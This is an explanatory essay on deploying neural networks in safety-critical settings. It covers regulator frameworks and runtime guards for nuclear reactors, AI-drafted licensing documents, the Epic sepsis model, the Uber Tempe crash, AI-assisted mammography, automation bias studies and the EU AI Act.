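In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper sorts uses of AI into four regions by how autonomous the AI is and how serious its failure could be.

| Region | Role of the AI | Effect of a failure on safety | What the regulators expect |
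|---|---|---|---|
| One | Informs people's decisions | Little or none | The most freedom in how to use it |
| Two | Acts with little or no human involvement | Little or none | Regular maintenance, because people have less time to correct a fault |
| Three | Informs people's decisions | Possibly serious | Thorough checks of each output before anyone acts on it |
| Four | Acts with little or no human involvement | Possibly serious | An AI that works properly, or sturdier systems that limit the damage |

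A tool that helps engineers design a safety system is in region three. Software that uses AI to control or protect the reactor is in region four, where people may not have time to check an output before it takes effect.

If a network's weights are fixed, enough tests without a failure can bound its failure rate in conditions like those tested. The three regulators state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, which is too strong if taken literally. But they are right to doubt testing alone, which they argue can't give significant assurance of safety for most AI systems because the systems are so complex.

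The regulators advise getting that assurance from the surrounding system. Conventional equipment can restrict the AI's inputs and outputs so that only safe outputs get through, and independent layers of protection can deal with failures that get past those restrictions. The regulators also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean no AI. Reactor operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and notice when it malfunctions, which they can't do with a large network.

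The paper applies these principles to several cases. In one, an AI-controlled machine might handle radioactive material inside a glove box, a sealed cabinet, so that workers receive a smaller dose. That benefit can justify using AI if the risk of damaging the cabinet is negligible. In another, an operator wants to use an auxiliary building's fire-detection camera system in a room full of safety equipment. The regulators advise examining the new conditions first, since the developers may not have trained or tested the system for them, a problem known as distribution shift. A missed fire would also be more serious in that room.

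The CNSC, ONR and NRC state at the outset that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. If one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still make their own assessment. For an AI that advises control-room staff, the regulators suggest that the operator start with existing standards for control rooms and software, identify what those standards fail to cover, and deal with the remaining risk. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't establish how much evidence an operator would need.

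### What regulators and the IAEA have published since

In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. It concluded that they were generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though some areas might need clarification. The agency's general rules can therefore apply to a neural network, even if no one has shown how a network can satisfy them. The NRC is also working with French and German organisations on methods for evaluating language software that helps regulators, for example by classifying reports of events at plants.

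The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, followed in September 2025 with *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. This technical report covers the design and maintenance of AI systems, the data they need, risk assessment and explainability. Researchers have for decades studied neural networks for monitoring equipment and diagnosing faults, but the IAEA warns that moving such tools from research into plants is not straightforward. The report's recommendations represent expert opinion rather than a consensus of IAEA member states, so they are not binding.

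The NRC plans to revise its AI strategy. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports on a September 2026 workshop where Caroline Carusone, the agency's chief AI officer, said that when a company applies to use AI, the NRC needs to understand what the AI does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. She said the agency's job was not to decide whether AI is good or bad. For a large network, how it could fail is the hardest of these questions to answer, but it is easier if the rest of the plant can tolerate any output the network might produce.

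### A guard on a control rod

Suppose a network adjusts one control rod to keep a reactor's power steady. Raising the rod increases power, because it then absorbs fewer neutrons. Every second the network proposes a movement $v_t$, in centimetres, and a runtime guard, a short program that engineers have checked separately, decides how much of it to allow. If $h_t$ is the rod's height, the guard calculates

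$$u_t = \max\big(-d,\ \min(d,\ v_t)\big), \qquad h_{t+1} = \max\big(a,\ \min(b,\ h_t + u_t)\big).$$

The first step limits the movement to $d$ in either direction. The second keeps the rod between the heights $a$ and $b$. Let $d$ be 0.5 cm, $a$ be 40 cm and $b$ be 60 cm. If the rod is at 59.8 cm and the network proposes raising it by 30 cm, the first step reduces this to 0.5 cm and the second stops the rod at 60 cm, so it moves 0.2 cm.

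Two claims now hold for every sequence of proposals, however long. A rod that starts between 40 and 60 cm stays there, because the second step can't return any other height. It also never moves more than half a centimetre in a second, because cutting a movement short at the edge of the range can only make it smaller. These are literal truths, and the proof does not mention the network's weights, so it remains valid after retraining. (The guard must also reject a proposal that isn't a number at all.)

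Those limits also restrict how much the network can change the reactor's reactivity, which measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. Reactivity is zero when power is constant and positive when power is rising. In uranium-235 fuel, a reactivity above about 0.0065 can multiply the power within a fraction of a second. Suppose each centimetre of rod movement changes reactivity by at most 0.0001. Moving the rod through its whole 20 cm range then changes reactivity by at most 0.002, less than a third of that threshold. If the reactor is steady when the network takes over, the network can't reach the threshold by moving this rod.

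The network can still raise the power too far by moving the rod steadily from the bottom of the range to the top. The protection system then drops the shutdown rods when the power reaches a fixed limit. It has its own sensors and takes no instructions from the network or the guard. Safety analysts already study a similar event, in which a faulty conventional control system withdraws rods at full speed. Their calculation doesn't depend on why the rods are moving. If the guard keeps the rod's speed and position within the limits of that calculation, the existing analysis also covers the worst the network can do with the rod.

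All of this rests on assumptions about the equipment:

- The guard knows the rod's true height. If the position sensor sticks at 50 cm and the network keeps asking for another half centimetre, the guard allows every request. After 40 seconds the rod is at 70 cm.
- The limits suit the reactor's present condition. The effect of each centimetre changes as the fuel burns, so engineers have to recalculate the limits.
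- The network has no other way to move the rod or change the limits.
- No single fault can disable both the guard and the protection system.

Engineers can check each of these by ordinary means, which is the main advantage of the design. They have to verify sensors, wiring and a few lines of code rather than a network that nobody fully understands.

A network could also assist the protection system if it were able to request a shutdown but not prevent one. If it missed an emergency, the four pressure channels would still vote as before. Its false alarms would cause extra shutdowns, though, and these carry a risk of their own.

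### When every output is within the limits

The guard doesn't ensure that the network controls the rod well. A network that moved the rod half a centimetre every second, alternating up and down, would satisfy both limits but make 86,400 movements a day and wear out the drive.

The CNSC, ONR and NRC give a less obvious example, an AI system that analyses a turbine's maintenance records to find jobs the plant could cut. The turbine uses the reactor's steam to generate electricity and isn't part of the reactor's protection system, but a mistake could still affect safety. Reduced maintenance could make the turbine stop unexpectedly more often, and each stop can lead to a reactor shutdown, which makes another demand on the protection system.

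If the protection system faces $\lambda$ demands a year and fails on each with probability $q$, the expected number of failures a year is

$$\lambda q.$$

Suppose $q$ is one in 100,000. If the AI's advice raises the number of demands from one a year to four, the expected failure rate rises from one in 100,000 years to one in 25,000 years. The protection system is as reliable as before, and every maintenance interval the AI recommended may have been within the permitted range.

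Operators would probably notice a change this large. If a plant averages one shutdown a year, chance alone would produce four or more in only about 2% of years. But an increase from 1 to 1.3 a year would take decades to distinguish from chance at a single plant. Limiting each output therefore isn't enough when the danger comes from many acceptable outputs combined. Someone also has to estimate the effect on the whole plant before following the advice, which here means asking engineers what each maintenance job prevents.

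### The PUR-1 test

Researchers have now connected a learning system to a real reactor in an arrangement like the one above. Idaho National Laboratory's July news release *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment on PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Computers in Idaho, the reactor and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia worked together in real time.

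The researchers first used an automatic feedback loop to adjust the reactor's power from Idaho. A digital twin, a computer model that tracks the reactor's condition, helped the system calculate how to move an auxiliary control rod. The researchers then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics. Reinforcement learning trains a model, usually a neural network, by rewarding actions that lead to good results. The system smoothed out small fluctuations in power without anyone at Purdue moving a rod by hand.

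The reactor's own safety system kept full control throughout. Chris Ritter, who directs the laboratory's computing and AI division, said the safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". The laboratory also stresses that the experimental system works alongside these controls, as the NRC requires, and does not replace them. It probably falls in the regulators' region two, since it acts by itself but its failure should have little effect on safety.

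The experiment shows that engineers can add such a model to a working reactor without giving it authority over the safety system. The laboratory's announcement omits the model's error rate and running time, so the experiment is not evidence that the model is reliable. A power plant would also be a much harder case than a low-power reactor with one auxiliary rod. Remote control depends on messages arriving on time, because a late correction can push the power the wrong way. A guard would therefore need a rule for lost or delayed messages, such as leaving the rod where it is.

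### An assistant for plant documents

Most of the AI now entering American plants reads documents. In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, the company Atomic Canyon (2026) released the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the country's nuclear fleet. Three industry bodies had picked the company through a competitive process and developed NIVA with it, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). In October, Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quoted an IEEE Spectrum report that AI had been offered to nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and accepted at most of them.

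NIVA answers questions in ordinary language from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports. A second part searches records of past plant events by meaning as well as by keyword. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* explains that the search relies on models Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents, with the help of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A tool to guide staff through technical problems is still in development.

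NIVA doesn't operate any equipment, and engineers can check its answers against the records they cite. But they can't tell from the citations which relevant records NIVA missed. Suppose ten past reports are relevant to a faulty valve and NIVA finds eight. All eight citations may be correct, but one of the two missing reports may describe the fault the engineer is facing. To measure how often NIVA misses records, plants would need to test it on questions for which experts have already found all the relevant records. They would also need to compare it with the keyword search it replaces, which misses records too.

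The consequences of NIVA's answers depend on how people use them. When a trainee asks what an acronym means, that use falls in region one. The same software falls in region three, where the regulators expect thorough checks, when an engineer uses an answer to decide how to maintain a shutdown system. A plant therefore can't assess NIVA's risk once and apply the result to every use.

### The case for AI in licensing

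Before a company can build and run a reactor, it must convince the regulator that it has identified the hazards and controlled them. This takes years and a great deal of writing, and developers hope language models will shorten the process. The pressure to shorten it has grown since May 2025, when the US president ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

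TerraPower is building a new type of reactor, the Natrium, in Wyoming. TerraPower's founder, Bill Gates, says in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that the company uses AI to check its plans and designs and to help with paperwork such as Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) permits. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, spent four years building models that the NRC uses to evaluate the Natrium project. He says AI can get a draft "between 70 and 90%" of the way to completion, but an expert must examine the result and remains responsible for it. He thinks the time saved on documents leaves more time for developing and testing safety measures.

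The newspaper also describes a more restricted use in a University of Wyoming project, led by Laura de Sousa Oliveira, to predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel. A language model will pass data between established simulation programs and catch common errors, while those programs do the physics calculations. This has some of the advantages of the rod guard, because tested software produces the numbers. The language model could still give those programs the wrong input, so someone would have to check the inputs as well as the results.

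### The criticism by Guerra and Khlaaf

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) against using AI to write licensing documents. They wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry. The institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI To Build Nuclear Power Plants* notes that both nevertheless support nuclear power, and that Guerra argues it is safe because people spend so much time on licensing and on learning from failures.

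Their main argument is that regulators require licensing documents so that the people responsible for a reactor will understand and control its risks. Writing a safety argument forces engineers to work out what could go wrong and compare ways to prevent it. If a model writes the text, a company could have a complete application without anyone having done that thinking.

Guerra and Khlaaf also warn that a model can write convincing text that gets a rule wrong or leaves out a hazard. Reviewers may miss such errors, partly because people tend to trust automated output, and a careful enough review might take longer than writing the document unaided. As evidence, they cite a 2025 study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. They add that an attacker could tamper with a model or its training data to make an unsafe design look safe, and that AI companies would hold sensitive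 reactor designs.

Some of this evidence is weak or dated. Guerra and Khlaaf contrast the scores of GPT-4o and a Claude model on a test of short factual questions, which were below 50%, with the 95–99% reliability they say is expected of nuclear systems. These figures aren't comparable, because a wrong answer in a quiz is not a failure of a safety system. The models are also old, and an engineer drafting an application would normally give the model the relevant documents instead of relying on its memory. The programming study also used tools from early 2025, and it examined work other than drafting applications.

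Their argument about the purpose of licensing doesn't depend on those figures and would still apply to a much better model. They also rely on a NASA review from March 2025, which found no good evidence that language models could write all or part of a safety argument. No study in the review had measured how automation affects the people who must supervise it. The NASA researchers doubted that further training on suitable documents would help, because text that resembles earlier safety arguments can't be expected to reflect new knowledge about how such arguments fail.

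How far this counts against Harter's approach depends on which part of the application the AI drafts. A table of required permits is mostly clerical, and an expert can compare it with the regulations line by line. But an expert can check every sentence of an argument that no single fault can stop the cooling pumps and still not notice a missing fault. No simple program can guard against this, because nobody has a complete list of faults to compare the argument with. The remaining 10 to 30% of the work may be the most important part if it includes finding the missing faults.

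In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the AI Now Institute calls on the US government to prohibit generative AI throughout permitting. A total ban goes further than the evidence supports, since it could also rule out uses that are easy to check, such as finding an earlier application or spotting two different values for the same pump. A narrower rule would address the main objection by requiring the engineers who sign a safety argument to work it out themselves, while allowing them to use AI afterward to look for mistakes in it.

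An experiment could test both sides' claims. Teams of qualified engineers would prepare the same section of an application for a design with hazards the organisers already know. Some teams would start from an AI draft and others would work without one. The organisers would then compare the hours spent and the hazards missed, and question each team about the design without the document in front of them. If the teams with AI drafts finished sooner, missed no more hazards and understood the design equally well, the critics' main argument would be much weaker.

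## How do neural networks compare with people in life-or-death decisions?

A reactor has a separate shutdown system that can override a network. In a hospital or on a city street, the backup is usually a person, often one who used to do the whole job. Anyone introducing a network there has to find out whether it does better than that person would, and whether the person still catches its mistakes. Two well-documented failures show how a network can do worse than people and how people can miss its mistakes.

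### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. It is a form of logistic regression, not a neural network, but each hospital still had to find out whether it worked on its own patients, because Epic had fitted it to past data from elsewhere.

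In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, during which the model calculated a new score every 15 minutes. They counted any score of 6 or more as an alert and used official surveillance criteria, diagnostic codes and signs of organ damage to decide which patients had sepsis.

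| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis that doctors had not treated in time.

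Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, who attributes the gap to the label. Epic identified sepsis from hospital bills, which vary between hospitals, and set its onset at the moment a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict sepsis that doctors have already recognised. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct by its own definition, but he considers that definition wrong for patients. This is the proxy-label problem again, and the inputs made it worse because they included antibiotic orders, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could raise the score. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study whose researchers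 also suspected that the model was partly picking up doctors' suspicions.

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). It released the new model in August 2022, with a definition of sepsis that matches the international consensus. The model combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients.

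*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same places. The updated model still worked reasonably well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

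The new model is a real improvement, but it still raises many false alarms. When the cut-off was set to catch 60% of cases at each site, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The right cut-off ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. At Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases had to be left out because the model is unreliable in the first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

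### The seconds before the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed what the system did. This table draws on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

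| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path, or action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
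| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system holds back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The system tracked a woman crossing the road for more than five seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to discard an object's past positions whenever its classification changed. Each time the label switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, the system lost the evidence that she was steadily crossing the road. It then either treated her as stationary or assumed she was travelling along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles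 usually do.

The car had enough time to stop. Its system limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, reached gradually. From about 20 metres per second (45 mph), the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed.

By the time the system recognised the danger, the car was too close to stop within those limits. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator received no warning when the pause began. After the pause, the system was not allowed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. If it had applied maximum braking at once, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit her at under 20 mph.

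The errors in recognising the woman who was killed became fatal because of rules that people had written, and perfectly verified recognition software would not have fixed those rules. Uber's cars had driven this 11-mile route about 50,000 times, but that experience revealed almost nothing about the risk of death, because human drivers covering the same distance would be involved in only about 0.006 deaths at the average American rate.

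The car also had a much simpler safeguard, automatic emergency braking fitted by its manufacturer, Volvo. This switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Still, a separate emergency brake could have acted as a runtime guard, and after the crash Uber made Volvo's system available while its own was driving.

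### Trials in which AI helped

Some of the best evidence for neural networks in medicine comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or one that used AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them (Lund University, 2026).

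Early results showed that AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore focused on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening. Screening that misses fewer dangerous cancers should lead to fewer interval cancers.

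HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer (epocrates, 2026), so the extra detections did not come from calling more healthy women back.

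ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That is the observed difference, but the rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. Numbers this small are consistent with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, and it did. It is good evidence that AI can save a large amount of radiologists' time without missing more dangerous cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevents them from being missed.

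In 2024, Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues reported a trial in Taiwan that measured deaths among 15,965 hospital patients whose electrocardiograms a neural network had read. In one group, doctors received the network's warnings about their high-risk patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was only just statistically significant, so the trial needs repeating, but few medical AI systems have any evidence of this kind.

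Doctors made the decisions in both trials, so the results support doctors working with a network, not a network working alone. The Swedish procedure was also cautious, because a radiologist read even the mammograms with very low risk scores.

### How well people supervise machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by accepting its wrong advice or by failing to notice a problem it has missed. A safety plan that depends on "a human in the loop" works only if the person can overcome this tendency.

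The operator in Tempe had three weeks of training and had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands just above the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up one second before it. Phone records show she was streaming a television programme.

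The operator chose to stream television, but Uber's practices made inattention more likely. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the camera recordings that could show whether operators were watching the road. The NTSB calls the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her less hard.

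Paying attention isn't enough to prevent automation bias, however. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

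These figures make it possible to estimate when human review improves accuracy. Let $e$ be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, $a$ the reviewer's accuracy when the AI is right, and $b$ the reviewer's accuracy when it is wrong. The reviewer's overall accuracy is

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,b,$$

compared with $1-e$ for the AI alone. Review therefore helps only if

$$\frac{e}{1-e} > \frac{1-a}{b}.$$

With $a=0.82$ and $b=0.46$, an experienced radiologist's review improves on the AI only if the AI is wrong in more than 28% of cases. With $a=0.80$ and $b=0.20$, the threshold rises to 50%. Below these thresholds, reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. This calculation is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, since choosing a neighbouring category may not change what happens to the patient, and people might behave differently with a more reliable AI. But it shows that adding a reviewer doesn't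 automatically make a system safer.

Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six imaginary cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors.

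Patel, in a newsletter on healthcare innovation, reports diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% with correct suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points in the cases that had them.

Twenty hours of training and complete freedom to ignore ChatGPT's suggestions did not protect the doctors in the trial from bad advice. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice, so it does not show that these doctors would have done better without ChatGPT.

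More specific warnings may help. In a later randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Some doctors also saw how accurate the model usually is and a traffic-light rating of its advice for each case, calculated from the assessments of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The rating directs doctors' attention to doubtful cases, but it will be green if the other models all make the same error as ChatGPT-5.1.

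These results suggest treating human oversight as a component with its own failure rate. A hospital can measure that rate by slipping known errors into the network's advice and counting how many its staff catch. It can also have doctors record their own judgement before they see the advice, which keeps the two opinions more independent. Neither step helps if the person has no time to act, as in Tempe, where the alarm gave the operator 0.2 seconds.

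### The case for comparing networks with people

Brynjolfsson and McAfee responded to all three of the risks they raised by arguing that a network should be compared with the best available alternative. People often do badly in this comparison. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people were killed on American roads in 2018, and it linked the large majority of these deaths directly to human error. If a network would cause fewer deaths, refusing to use it because nobody can prove it safe means accepting the additional deaths. Waymo's injury record is the best evidence so far that society can actually face this choice.

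People are also biased, and their biases can be harder to expose. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make it far easier to know whether discrimination has occurred. A recruiter who rejects a woman may not know the real reason, and nobody can ask the recruiter to judge the same application again as if it came from a man. With a trained model, an investigator can change one word on 10,000 résumés and compare the scores. They can also examine the label and training examples the developers chose. *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that discrimination is easier to detect because building an algorithm forces someone to state exactly what it should predict and from what data.

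Kleinberg and colleagues add that these benefits depend on appropriate rules. The health-cost case supports this, since the researchers could trace the bias only because they had unusual access to the software. When firms refuse such access, an algorithm's decisions can be as hard to examine as a recruiter's.

Doctors also use treatments without fully understanding how they work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that lithium became a standard treatment for bipolar disorder without a known mechanism. Trials had shown that these drugs worked. London argues that doctors should likewise judge a diagnostic system mainly by careful tests of its accuracy, because medical theories are often too incomplete to make an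 explanation trustworthy.

London is right that a well-tested opaque system can be safer than a well-explained one that nobody has tested. But many AI systems are tested less than the drugs London compares them with. Regulators normally require trials before a drug goes on sale, while hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers had checked it adequately. It is also harder to generalize from one good trial of a network, because its accuracy can change with the scanner, the mix of patients or local habits in ordering blood tests, while an aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital. And if a readable model is just as accurate, as Rudin argues it often is, patients gain nothing from the use of an opaque one.

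A new system that beats the average unaided person may still be worse than a person with a simpler tool. In Tempe, one alternative to Uber's system was an ordinary driver in a Volvo with its emergency braking switched on. Volvo's simulation suggests that this alternative would have saved the woman's life.

### Shared errors and strange cases

A neural network can make fewer mistakes than doctors on average and still risk a much larger failure, because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while different doctors make different mistakes. Suppose an unusual form of a disease affects 1,000 patients a year, and doctors miss it 20% of the time, independently of one another. They will miss about 200 cases, and almost never more than 240. Suppose instead that every hospital uses the same network, with a 10% chance that a flaw in its training makes it miss every case and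 a 90% chance that it misses none. The network misses 100 cases on average, half as many as the doctors. But if it has the flaw, it misses all 1,000, and a patient who goes to another hospital for a second opinion gets the same wrong answer.

A public authority could reasonably accept a slightly higher average to avoid that outcome. It could also require hospitals to use different networks, though networks trained on similar data may share the error.

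A shared system is, in principle, easier to correct than many individual people. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, a correction that could make every car in the fleet safer. But repairs may spread slowly. In August 2025, three years after Epic released its new sepsis model, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Hospitals also adjust the new model to their own patients, which makes an identical error everywhere less likely but means that each version needs its own test.

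Another objection is that people notice when a case is strange. An attentive driver doesn't have to decide whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist before slowing down. A doctor can see at once that the asthma rule from the pneumonia study must be wrong. People can use this common sense in situations that neither the training data nor the specification covers.

People's ability to notice odd cases is also unreliable, especially when they are concentrating on something else. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues placed a picture of a gorilla in a set of lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for small growths. Twenty did not notice the gorilla. Doctors at Michigan Medicine did better than the first sepsis model, but they still failed to treat some patients in time. The ability to notice odd cases is therefore a reason to keep people involved where they have the time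 and information to use it, but it doesn't establish that they will make fewer serious errors overall.

### Who is responsible

When a doctor or driver makes a fatal mistake, it is usually clear whom to question first. It is less clear with an automated system, because many people contribute to its mistakes. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB identifies causes but does not assign legal blame.

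The courts dealt only with the operator. In 2019 a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. The term fits only partly here. The operator could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but other people programmed the one-second pause and removed her colleague from the car.

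The facts in this case were unusually clear because the car had recorded its classifications and plans several times a second, which no human driver could do. Responsibility was still hard to assign because several people had each made a decision that was fatal only in combination with the others. A company can reduce this problem before deployment by naming who approves each safety limit and who must act if the supervisors stop paying attention.

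### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns several of these concerns into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include AI for listed uses, such as hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. These duties largely don't apply to cars, because the EU approves vehicles under separate rules.

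Article 10 requires developers to document where their data came from and what the data are supposed to measure, look for gaps, and check for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and people the system is intended for. These requirements would apply to a sepsis label taken from hospital bills, or to X-rays from only two hospitals, but a developer could meet them on paper and still miss a shortcut that nobody suspected.

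Checking for bias often requires sensitive information, such as a person's ethnic origin, that data protection law restricts. Article 10 of the EU AI Act already allowed some use of this information to look for bias, and a 2026 amendment extends the legal basis for doing so, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment makes it easier for developers to measure gaps between groups, which they can't do once they have deleted the information.

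Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. The article names automation bias and requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of it. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness is not enough, so to know whether oversight is effective, a developer would have to measure how many errors the supervisors catch.

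Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system resilient to errors and faults, possibly with backup systems. They must also protect it against attacks such as tampering with its training data. The article sets no minimum accuracy, which makes sense for a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices. The appropriate level for a particular use therefore depends on technical standards and the people who apply them. The article also doesn't require a comparison with doctors or any other alternative.

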